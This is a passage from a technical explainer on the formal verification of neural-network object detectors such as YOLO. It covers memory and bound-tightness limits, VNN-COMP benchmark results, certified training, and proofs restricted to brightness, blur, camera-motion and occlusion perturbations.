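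Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO model with 640 × 640 pixel input images, and conclude that formal verification is infeasible in practice. Their estimate is of the same order as the memory needed for two full tables for YOLO26. The estimate can't apply to IBP, which stores only two numbers per neuron, so it needs little more memory than running the detector normally.

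Full tables also waste memory, because most of their entries are zero in the early layers. Each neuron in YOLOv2's first layer depends on only 27 input values, from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with three colours. A full table linking this layer to the input would take 11.5 terabytes, but storing only the 27 weights for each neuron takes 0.6 gigabytes. Verifiers that store convolutions this way save the most memory in the early layers, which have the most neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of nnenum, one of the competing tools, needs less memory because its developers improved how it handles convolutions.

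The saving shrinks with depth because the patch grows. A second 3 × 3 layer extends it to 5 × 5 pixels, and each halving of the grid doubles its growth per layer. By the last layers of YOLOv2, the patch is wider than the image, so the formulas for the central cells involve every input value.

A verifier can also leave out rows it doesn't need. To prove that one object doesn't disappear, it may be enough to bound ten boxes near that object. For YOLO26, this takes 840 rows, or 4 gigabytes per table. Proving that no extra boxes appear involves all 8,400 boxes, though the verifier can process them in batches, which takes more time but less memory. With either approach, the verifier must still compute bounds for the neurons in the inner layers before it can bound each ReLU with straight lines.

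### What depth does to the bounds

IBP fits in memory at any realistic size, but its bounds can become exponentially looser with depth. Suppose one layer turns two values $a$ and $b$ into their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds and subtracts these results and halves them, which gives $a$ and $b$ again. If both values start between −1 and 1, IBP puts the sum and the difference between −2 and 2, and then puts $a$ and $b$ between −2 and 2 as well. Each such pair of layers doubles the width of the interval, so after twenty layers it is 1,024 times too wide.

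CROWN's formulas avoid this loss because the terms in $b$ cancel. The remaining error comes from ReLUs whose input could be negative or positive. For an input between −$w$ and $w$, the straight line that bounds the ReLU from above is $w/2$ too high at zero, so doubling the interval's width doubles the error. This error widens the intervals in later layers, so more of them include zero. Kotha, Brix and colleagues note in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) that efficient verifiers depend critically on tight bounds for the inner layers.

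### Undecided neurons and worst cases

A ReLU causes no error if its input is certainly positive or certainly negative. The undecided ones are what force a verifier to split the problem, and their number depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. A problem set called Relusplitter demonstrates this. Its authors take a network and a property from an older benchmark and rewrite the network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. For example, suppose a neuron's input $z$ is always between 1 and 3, so that its ReLU simply returns $z$. The expression

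$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z)$$

also equals $z$, but both of its ReLUs are undecided. In 2026 the two best tools solved all 120 problems in this set, which includes some of the original networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that computes bounds without splitting, solved 52.

The competition's small YOLO has about 167,000 neurons. If only 1% were undecided, there would be 2^1,670 combinations, a number with 503 digits. A verifier usually has to check only a tiny fraction of them, because one good split can settle a huge number at once.

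The NP-completeness of exact verification comes from a connection to logic, which another of the competition's problem sets, SAT ReLU, illustrates. Its problems start from 3-SAT, the question of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test this clause:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

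is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for every variable. This sum is zero only when each variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second of at most 0 has therefore solved the logic problem.

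A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would thus also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly. No one knows whether such a method exists, so NP-completeness doesn't prove that verification must take exponential time. It also doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. For example, four tools solved all 100 problems in the SAT ReLU set, which have up to 100 variables.

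Exact verification may be infeasible for today's YOLO detectors because of memory requirements and loose bounds. Liu and colleagues infer from NP-completeness that it is infeasible for large networks, but this doesn't follow. NP-completeness also doesn't explain why detectors are harder to verify than classifiers, because it applies equally to both.

### Layers that are harder than ReLU

To handle max pooling, a verifier can rewrite the larger of two values as $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, so finding the largest of four takes three extra ReLUs. YOLOv2's first pooling layer has about 1.4 million outputs and would add over four million ReLUs. The layer causes no error if the verifier can already prove which of the four values is largest. But neighbouring pixels often have similar values, so even a small perturbation can change which is largest.

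Recent Ultralytics detectors use SiLU instead of ReLU. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, which gives a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. If a verifier uses a straight line as the upper bound on this curve between −1 and 1, the line is up to 0.23 too high. Splitting the interval at zero reduces the largest error to 0.05 on each half. For ReLU, the same split removes the error completely. A verifier can therefore finish with a ReLU neuron after one split but may have to split a SiLU neuron many times.

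Until 2023, α,β-CROWN could branch only on ReLUs. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tool's developers extended branching to general curved functions that year. Networks with SiLU or attention can therefore be verified in principle, but the competition's results for attention show that this remains hard.

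The competition tests attention on two small vision transformers, which classify CIFAR-10 images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and kept them shallow, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The two models classify only 60% and 62% of images correctly. In the perturbation set, every colour value can change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness level. In 2023 α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each, and in 2026 it proved 123.

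ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved in 2026, but this result is doubtful. The proposers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the set can hardly expose a verifier that wrongly declares a proof. Another verifier, Marabou, also reported all 200 as proved in 2023. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team found this result unsound, because the solver Marabou relied on could rule out counterexamples where some were expected.

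### The competition's detector benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the YOLO benchmark, which entered the competition in 2023 as an unscored problem set. The network's small backbone has five residual layers, each of which adds its input to the result of its computations, and uses only convolutions, average pooling and ReLUs. The images are small but the grid has as many cells as the original's, so each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels instead of 32 × 32. Every pixel value can change by a bounded amount, and the verifier checks only whether some box in the raw output still detects the object.

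Kotha and colleagues studied all 464 queries from which the competition had drawn 72 at random. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of them, or three quarters, in under four seconds each without tightening the bounds of any inner layer. It proved 48 of the other 116 within five minutes.

They then added a method called INVPROP, which uses the definition of failure to tighten the bounds. In this benchmark, a counterexample must make every relevant box fail at once. In the earlier example of an object near a cell border, the left box fails only if the brightness $t$ is above 0.6, and there the right box scores more than 0.6, well over the threshold, so the two can't fail together. The verifier proves this without splitting the range of $t$, because it uses the failure of one box to tighten the bounds on the other.

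INVPROP applies the same idea to neurons inside the network, computing bounds that have to hold only for inputs that could still be counterexamples. The computation needed to do this for every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues used it only on the last two inner layers of the YOLO network. This let them prove six more queries, for a total of 54 out of 116, and solve almost all the others they had solved faster than before. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

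By 2026 the benchmark was in the competition's regular track, where it had 72 queries and an average limit of five minutes each. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | 8 | 64 |

None of the tools found a counterexample. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple's low score probably reflects its hardware more than its method, because it ran without a graphics card and three quarters of the original queries need no splitting.

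The best result, 92%, is only slightly better than the 87% that Kotha and colleagues reached on the full set in 2023. The difference may be larger on the hard queries. If the 72 queries are typical of the 464, about 54 are easy, and α,β-CROWN proved roughly 12 of the 18 hard ones (two thirds), compared with about half in 2023.

The tools in the competition have improved, and better hardware does not explain the progress, since the organisers have offered the same graphics cards since 2023. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of α,β-CROWN that derives new constraints from subproblems it has already proved and reuses them on others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a further addition that cuts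 away the parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. This more than halved the running time on one type of control problem.

Brückner and colleagues object that the queries cover only chosen anchor boxes and classes, so even proving all 72 would not verify a detector. The property also has no IoU condition, so a box could move off the object while keeping its class and confidence. The property doesn't limit false boxes either.

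The second detector benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, is in the extended track, which is for problem sets that fewer than half of the teams voted for. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each solved all 39 of its queries in 2026. Its two networks have about 100,000 parameters and include max pooling, but only two input numbers can vary, so a verifier can split the input range directly. Solved queries include both proofs and counterexamples. The tools proved 11 properties and found counterexamples to the other 28, so the detector failed in 72% of the cases.

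### Whether size is the barrier

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on the competition's classifiers and on the two detector benchmarks. The classifiers let us test the common explanation that detectors are hard to verify because of their number of parameters.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
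| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 0.1 million | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 0.07 million | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO | not reliably listed | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The competition's overview lists a parameter count for YOLO, but it also lists the network as having between 1 and 308 inputs, which is too few for colour images of 52 × 52 pixels.

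The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property for it, up from 15 in 2023. The transformers have the highest share of undecided cases. About 124 million of VGG-16's parameters are in its last three layers, which together have fewer than 10,000 neurons. A convolutional layer can produce millions of neurons from a few thousand weights because it applies them at every position in the image.

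The table doesn't rank the networks by difficulty, though, because the proposers chose the queries in different ways. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed images that a simple version of CROWN could already verify, but they kept such images in the YOLO set. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel, so very few inputs vary even though the image is large. The 18 proofs for VGG-16 therefore don't show that a verifier could handle arbitrary changes of a realistic size to all the pixels.

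In a full-size detector, all 1,228,800 input values may vary, the early layers have millions of neurons that could be undecided, and the network may contain SiLU or attention. The small YOLO avoids most of these difficulties because its designers removed the original backbone, so we can't infer from its results how verifiers would perform on that backbone.

### Building a network that can be verified

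The small YOLO was modified to suit the verifier, and anyone free to choose a detector can do the same. Lowering the resolution saves the most memory. Halving the width and height of the image leaves a quarter of the inputs and, if the cells stay the same size in pixels, a quarter of the boxes, so the table of weights shrinks to a sixteenth. For YOLO26, it would fall from 3,468 gigabytes to 217 at 320 × 320 pixels and to 14 at 160 × 160, which fits on one of the competition's graphics cards. But a pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the original image would be only 10 pixels tall at 160 × 160, so this suits uses where the objects are large in the picture.

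A smaller backbone has fewer layers in which bounds can loosen. Average pooling, which made verification much faster for Brückner and colleagues, removes one source of undecided choices. Replacing SiLU with ReLU should help for a similar reason, but the detector would need retraining and might lose accuracy.

The small YOLO's designers also used adversarial training, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. This makes counterexamples rarer, so more of the properties are true. It doesn't directly make the properties easier to prove, because the network can resist attacks and still have loose bounds.

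They also added an ℓ1 penalty, which penalizes absolute values. When applied to a network's weights, it limits how fast bounds loosen. If a neuron's inputs all have intervals of the same width, IBP gives their weighted sum an interval of that width multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so weights that are smaller in absolute value produce narrower intervals.

Certified training goes further and includes the bounds themselves in the training objective. For each training image, the program uses IBP to compute the worst scores that the perturbation set could allow, and then adjusts the weights to improve them. IBP is loose, so training on these bounds alone restricts the network severely. The usual compromise is a mixture,

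$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{attack}} + w\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on the worst image that an attack found, $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the error that the bounds allow, and $w$ sets the balance. One of the competition's two vision transformers used a weight of only 0.01 for the IBP part.

Ladner and colleagues report how well this works for six classifiers. In the table, "Certified" means the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds.

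| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

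On CIFAR-10, training for an allowed change of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers the standard network's accuracy from 83.5% to 57.2%. Timeouts become rarer, probably because the stronger training keeps the bounds tighter. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has fewer certified images, and more than twice as many of its images time out. Some of those may well be robust, so a better verifier could certify more images for the wide network than for the standard one.

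The same approach could work for a detector, but its objective would need more parts. For the box that should find an object, training would have to raise the lower bound on the confidence score and keep the true class's score above the others. It would also have to lower the upper bound on the confidence score for YOLOv2's other 840 or so boxes, except those that overlap an object well enough to be acceptable. The objective would need to cover position too, but training on IoU limits from plain interval arithmetic would reduce accuracy to correct an error that exists only in the bounds. Using the exact IoU limits of Cohen and colleagues would avoid this.

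Such training relies on IBP, so memory would not prevent it even at 640 × 640 pixels. Accuracy is the likelier obstacle. A certified classifier only has to keep one score above the others, and on CIFAR-10 it does this for about a third of images at a perturbation size of 8/255. A detector has to keep the class, confidence and position right for every object in the image, so the share of images it could be certified on would probably be lower at the same perturbation size.

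## Restricting the input changes to brightness, blur or a few other parameters

Verifying a detector becomes much easier if the pixels cannot all vary independently. When a picture gets brighter, every pixel changes by the same amount, so each brighter or darker version can be described by a single number. The verifier then has to cover the range of that number instead of the ranges of half a million pixel values.

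### A line instead of a square

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The detector's confidence score is the second value minus the first, and the property to verify is that this score stays above 0.05. If each pixel can change independently by up to 0.1, the possible images form a square, with the first value between 0.3 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 0.7. The score is 0 at the corner (0.5, 0.5), so the property is false. If both pixels must change by the same amount $t$, the possible images $(0.4+t,\ 0.6+t)$ form a diagonal line across the square. The score is 0.2 everywhere on this line, so the property holds.

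A proof for independent pixel changes also covers brightness changes of the same size, because the square of independent changes contains the line of brightness changes. A proof for brightness alone leaves almost all of the square unverified.

An ordinary verifier can handle the line if an extra layer in front of the network turns $t$ into an image:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} t + \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

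The layer is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it needs no approximation. On its own it doesn't help IBP, because separate intervals for the two pixels again cover the whole square. Splitting the range of $t$ in half solves this. For $t$ between −0.1 and 0, the pixels lie between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.5 and 0.6, so the score is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same lower bound, and the two halves together prove the property. Cutting the range into $k$ equal pieces replaces the square with $k$ small squares along the diagonal, which together have $1/k$ of its area. The number of pieces doesn't depend on the size of the image.

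Verifiers that track formulas benefit even without splitting, because the two $t$ terms in the score cancel. They also use less memory. For YOLO26, the table of weights linking the outputs to the input shrinks from 1,228,800 columns to one, which reduces its size from 3,468 gigabytes to 2.8 megabytes. The tables for the inner layers stay large if the verifier works backwards from the output. A verifier that works forwards avoids them, because it stores only a slope and a constant for each of a neuron's two bounds. Brückner and colleagues note that forward formulas miss some dependencies between neurons, but splitting a single parameter can partly make up for this.

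### Contrast, haze and blur as extra layers

Contrast works the same way. Multiplying every pixel $x$ by $1+c$ gives $x + cx$, and because the original image is fixed, this is a constant plus a weight times $c$. For haze, *DeepCert* (2021) blends each pixel with the colour $C$ of the mist:

$$x' = (1-ε)\,x + ε\,C.$$

This is also a straight line, from the clear image at ε = 0 to uniform mist at ε = 1.

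Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A small grid called a kernel holds the weights. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, add a strength $z$ that runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (full blur). For camera shake at an angle of 45°, their 3 × 3 kernel is

$$K(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & z/3 \\ 0 & 1-2z/3 & 0 \\ z/3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

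The kernel's weights always add up to 1, which preserves the overall brightness. A pixel of 0.9 whose two diagonal neighbours are 0.3 and 0.6 becomes $0.9 - 0.3z$, or 0.6 at full blur. Applying the constant part of the kernel to the image gives the constant for every pixel of the extra layer, and applying the part that multiplies $z$ gives the weight.

An older method covered every possible kernel of a given size by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. Brückner and Lomuscio report that even with 3 × 3 kernels, its verified accuracy on small classifiers ranged from 0% to 30%.

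### Results for whole detectors

IoUCert, the verifier by Brückner and colleagues, verifies SSD and YOLO models against such changes. The models have average pooling and return only the highest-scoring box. The tables show for how many of 50 images IoUCert proved the model robust, and the mean time per image, whatever the outcome. Pixel sizes are input image widths.

| Brightness change | SSD, 128 px | YOLOv2, 52 px | YOLOv3, 64 px | YOLOv3, 128 px |
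|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48, 29 s | 50, 4 s | 50, 3 s | 50, 10 s |
| 0.05 | 45, 405 s | 50, 13 s | 50, 10 s | 50, 108 s |
| 0.1 | 40, 731 s | 47, 24 s | 50, 20 s | 50, 191 s |
| 0.3 | 9, 458 s | 28, 39 s | 50, 56 s | 42, 381 s |
| 0.5 | 0, 222 s | 4, 10 s | 47, 90 s | 40, 593 s |
| 0.8 | 0, 11 s | 0, 1 s | 36, 106 s | 23, 535 s |
| 1.0 | 0, 6 s | 0, 1 s | 28, 104 s | 12, 304 s |

| Contrast change | SSD, 128 px | YOLOv2, 52 px | YOLOv3, 64 px | YOLOv3, 128 px |
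|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49, 24 s | 50, 3 s | 50, 3 s | 50, 10 s |
| 0.05 | 47, 171 s | 50, 5 s | 50, 8 s | 50, 101 s |
| 0.1 | 42, 359 s | 50, 9 s | 50, 16 s | 50, 168 s |
| 0.3 | 30, 886 s | 48, 33 s | 50, 39 s | 43, 350 s |
| 0.5 | 14, 743 s | 36, 36 s | 49, 59 s | 40, 429 s |
| 0.8 | 0, 4 s | 0, 3 s | 49, 115 s | 35, 571 s |
| 1.0 | 0, 4 s | 0, 2 s | 0, 44 s | 0, 136 s |

Brückner and colleagues tested motion blur only on the YOLOv3 models, with a 5 × 5 kernel. Up to a strength of 0.3, IoUCert proved at least 49 of 50 images for both models at every angle. At full strength the results were:

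| Angle of blur | YOLOv3, 64 px | YOLOv3, 128 px |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 45, 91 s | 49, 433 s |
| 45° | 47, 101 s | 48, 450 s |
| 90° | 46, 87 s | 44, 368 s |
| 135° | 43, 91 s | 46, 452 s |

Of the 5,600 queries behind these results, only three reached the time limit, all for the SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. In every other case where IoUCert found no proof of robustness, it showed that the detector is not robust. At a brightness change of 1.0, for example, the larger YOLOv3 is robust on 12 images and not robust on the other 38. IoUCert needed few splits, never averaging more than 47 branches per image for the SSD and YOLOv2.

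Times are longest for medium-sized changes. Small changes need little splitting, and large ones make failures easy to find.

The larger YOLOv3 is more accurate than the smaller model, with an average precision of 98.8% against 86.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but it tolerates less brightness change. The comparison isn't like for like, because Brückner and colleagues cropped the smaller model's images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size.

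Even with restricted input changes, verification can time out if the network itself is hard to bound. On the 64-pixel YOLOv3 with max pooling, 401 of 2,100 queries timed out, compared with none for the average-pooling version. At a contrast change of 0.3, IoUCert verified all 50 images for the average-pooling model but only 6 for the max-pooling model, timing out on the other 44.

### What the size of the change means

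Brückner and colleagues don't define the units of their brightness and contrast changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 levels in an ordinary photograph, which is easy to see. A change of 1.0 would turn any photograph completely white or black, leaving no visible runway to detect. Yet IoUCert proved 12 images robust at that size. Most likely, the extra layer adds $t$ without cutting off values above 1 or below 0, so the differences between pixels survive. The contrast results fit this explanation. A contrast change of 1.0 would allow multiplication by zero, which leaves a uniform picture, and at that size all four models fail on every image.

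A real camera cuts values off at 1. If two pixels are 0.6 and 0.95, brightening by 0.1 gives 0.7 and 1.05 in the extra layer but 0.7 and 1 in the camera. The overexposed photograph is not on the line, so the proof doesn't cover it. A verifier can include the upper cut-off by computing $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which adds one ReLU for each value that might exceed 1.

The IoUCert study gives no results for independent pixel noise, but an older experiment with Venus, the verifier that IoUCert extends, shows how much harder such noise is. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021), Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used Venus to check a Boeing classifier for 255 × 255 colour images, allowing two hours for each of 20 images. Venus completed proofs for all 20 images when pixels could change independently by up to 0.0001, for six at 0.001 and for none at 0.01.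 At 0.01 it found counterexamples for ten images and timed out on the other ten. The two studies used different networks and hardware, but IoUCert's 40 proofs for the SSD allowed changes of up to 0.1, ten times the largest in the Boeing test.

Loose bounds are only part of the reason. Networks are also less robust to noise than to brightness changes, because noise can alter each pixel in whichever direction does the most harm. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) describes a classifier that is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

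### From one parameter to four

Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces. Cutting each parameter's range into ten gives ten pieces for one parameter and 10,000 for four. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) tested both cases on an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. One network marks suspicious regions, and a second scores each 25 × 25 pixel crop. They verified the second, which has only about 92,000 learned parameters.

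In the one-parameter test, the fire's signal grows to twice its original strength, and the score must never fall below its starting value. α,β-CROWN settled each of the 2,011 queries within five minutes. It proved 1,134 and found counterexamples for the other 877, so in 44% of cases a stronger fire can get a lower score.

The four-parameter test varies the fire's position within a pixel (two numbers), its intensity and the spread of the sensor's blur, and the score must stay above the alarm threshold. With four hours per query, α,β-CROWN proved 548 cases, found counterexamples for 212 and left 1,251 (62%) undecided. The number of parameters may not be the only reason so many were undecided. The manufacturer's blur function uses operations that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network before the classifier, which gives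 the verifier more layers to bound. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation. Its error was below the sensor's noise level on the samples they checked, but they have not yet verified it.

### Moving the camera

Camera movement is harder to encode than brightness because each pixel shows a different point of the scene as the camera moves. When the camera turns, a pixel at the edge of a road sign may go from black to white to grey, which no single straight line can describe. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) encloses each pixel's value between upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a runway or a sign, and it gives an exact formula for where each pixel's content comes from in the original photograph.

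To find the line below a pixel's curve, they fit one to sampled values. The fitted line may rise above the curve between the samples, so they compute the largest possible violation and lower the line by that amount. The calculation uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the violation $J$ can change with the angle. Between two angles $a$ and $b$, the violation is at most

$$\frac{J(a)+J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}.$$

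Suppose the violation is 0.02 at one angle and 0.04 one degree away, and $L$ is 0.1 per degree. The limit is then 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. If the violation halfway between them is 0.03, the limits on the two halves are 0.05 and 0.06. The splitting continues until the largest limit is close enough to the largest violation found.

Durand and colleagues tested only classifiers, on 100 images from each of three collections. For sideways camera turns of up to 5°, they certified 25% of handwritten digits, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs. For the digits, the share was 76% at 1° and zero at 10°. They also tested a network that classifies whether a runway is visible, and certified 16% of its images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. These shares may understate the true robustness, because the verifier allows each pixel to lie anywhere between its two bounds and therefore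 also covers images that no camera position would produce. Computing the pixel bounds for CIFAR-10 took 1,859 seconds on average, and the verification itself took 41 seconds.

The pixel bounds do not depend on the network, so they could also be used with a detector. But the property would have to change, because the true box moves when the camera turns. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by 1° shifts objects near the middle of the image by about 17 pixels. A runway 35 pixels wide then moves by half its width, and its new box has an IoU of a third with the old one. A detector that followed the runway perfectly would fail a comparison with the original box. IoUCert computes its overlap limits for a fixed true box, so the verifier would have to compute the true box from the angle, or split the range of angles into pieces small enough that the box hardly moves within each one.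 Changes in brightness, contrast or haze don't cause this problem because they don't move objects.

Cars and pedestrians add another difficulty because they aren't flat. When the camera changes position, they hide different parts of the background, and a homography cannot represent this change. The formula for a pure rotation still holds for any scene because the camera's centre stays in place.

### Objects in the way

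Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, built a perturbation set for people and vehicles that appear near a parked aeroplane. They paste objects into copies of a photograph, one object per copy, and cover all weighted averages of the original $X_0$ and the copies $X_1, \dots, X_n$:

$$X = \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i X_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

With one copy, the set is a line from the empty scene to the same scene with, for example, a person in it. Between the two ends the person is partly transparent, so most images on the line are unrealistic. The set does not include the same person standing a metre further to the left.

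Their network locates 23 fixed points on the aeroplane, from which another program computes its position and orientation. For each point it outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores whose maximum marks the location. The computed orientation may be wrong by at most 10° in each angle, and the position by at most 4, 4 and 20 metres in the three coordinates. Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to convert these limits into a joint limit on all 23 points. The table shows how many cases they proved and the mean time per case.

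| Copies with an object | Objects beside the aeroplane | Objects overlapping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 of 200, 12 s | 187 of 196, 40 s |
| 2 | 198 of 200, 17 s | 148 of 192, 113 s |
| 3 | 198 of 200, 30 s | 101 of 157, 170 s |
| 4 | 194 of 200, 36 s | 65 of 126, 231 s |

An earlier method that checked each point separately proved 39 of the 126 cases in the last row, and none after Luo and Liu halved the permitted errors. When they cut the permitted errors to a tenth, their own method proved 1 of 53 cases with four overlapping objects, although 100 random samples per case found no failure in 36 of the 53.

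The same perturbation set would work for a box detector, since the aeroplane and its true box stay in place. IoU is a counterpart to the joint limit, because it depends on all four edges of a box together. But a pasted person may be an object the detector is supposed to report, so a property that forbids extra boxes would have to specify how solid the person must be before a "person" box becomes correct. A property that concerns only the aeroplane would not need this threshold.

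### Outside the chosen family

Engineers would want to test a landing system under haze, glare and camera shake anyway, and a proof for a visible brightness change is more useful to them than one for noise of a tenth of a brightness level. But the proof covers only images along the chosen line. Separate proofs for brightness and for blur don't cover an image that is both dark and blurred, and proofs for blur at 0° and 45° don't cover blur at 30°.

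Brightness and contrast are easy to encode together because $x + cx + b$ is still a weighted sum of the parameters $b$ and $c$. Contrast and blur multiply each other, so the extra layer would contain the product $cz$, which the verifier has to approximate. In both cases, the number of pieces grows as it did in the wildfire tests.

An attacker has no reason to stay on the line of images that varying one parameter produces, and can change whichever pixels do the most damage. Ordinary image storage also moves images off the line, because it rounds pixel values to whole levels. If a contrast change turns a pixel at level 123 into 135.3, the camera stores 135. Rounding shifts each pixel by a different amount, up to half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about five times the 0.0004 by which pixels could change independently when Cohen and colleagues verified their small runway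 detector. Rounding will rarely alter a detection, but a proof that covers only the exact line doesn't rule it out.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* addresses this gap for classifiers by combining blur-like distortions with independent noise in one perturbation set. For a detector, adding even a little independent noise to each pixel of the blurred or brightened image makes every pixel an independent input again. Splitting the range of the blur or brightness parameter then no longer removes all the uncertainty in the input.

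## Verifying only the last layers or the classification step

Another workaround leaves the backbone out of the proof. The verifier starts from the features that the backbone produces, or from an object that another program has cropped from the image. People also simplify what they prove about the output, checking the scores of one chosen box and ignoring its position.

| What the verifier checks | What a proof establishes | What someone must check elsewhere |
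|---|---|---|
| The head, starting from a set of feature values | The output is right for every feature value in the set | The backbone's features stay in the set |
| The scores of one chosen box, starting from pixels | The box keeps its class and enough confidence | The box's position, NMS and all other boxes |
| A separate classifier on a cropped object | The crop keeps its class under the allowed changes | The detector finds the object and crops it correctly |

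Checking one box's scores makes the property easier to write and leaves fewer outputs to bound, but the verifier still has to analyze the whole backbone. The competition's small YOLO is verified in roughly this way. The sonar detector of Aubard and colleagues was too large to verify even for a single-box property.

### A safe head behind an unsafe backbone

If the verifier starts just before the last layer, the proof takes almost no computation. YOLOv2's last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the 1,024 features in one grid cell. If every feature can vary within its own interval, even IBP gives the exact minimum of this sum, because each feature appears only once. The same holds for the difference between two class scores. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses the same structure in the image classifier ResNet18, whose head is a single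 layer that maps 512 features to ten scores.

The difficulty is the set of feature values. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a backbone turns them into two features:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(100(x_1 - x_2)), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

The head computes $s = z_1 - 0.5z_2$ from two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and reports a pedestrian if $s$ is positive. In the training images that contain a pedestrian, $z_1$ ranged from 1 to 3 and $z_2$ from 0.8 to 1.2. The lowest $s$ for these ranges is $1 - 0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.4$, so the head provably reports a pedestrian for every pair of features within them.

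A new photograph of a pedestrian has pixel values 0.51 and 0.49. Its features are 2 and 1, and $s$ is 1.5. Darkening the first pixel by 0.008 and brightening the second by the same amount, about two of the 255 brightness levels, changes the features to 0.4 and 1. Then $s$ falls to −0.1, and the detector misses the pedestrian. The proof about the head is still correct, but it doesn't cover a $z_1$ of 0.4.

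To rule out this failure, the verifier would also have to bound the backbone. If each pixel can change by up to ε, $z_1$ can fall by 200ε, so the features are guaranteed to stay within the ranges only if ε is at most 0.005. For a real backbone, this calculation takes too much memory or gives bounds that are too loose.

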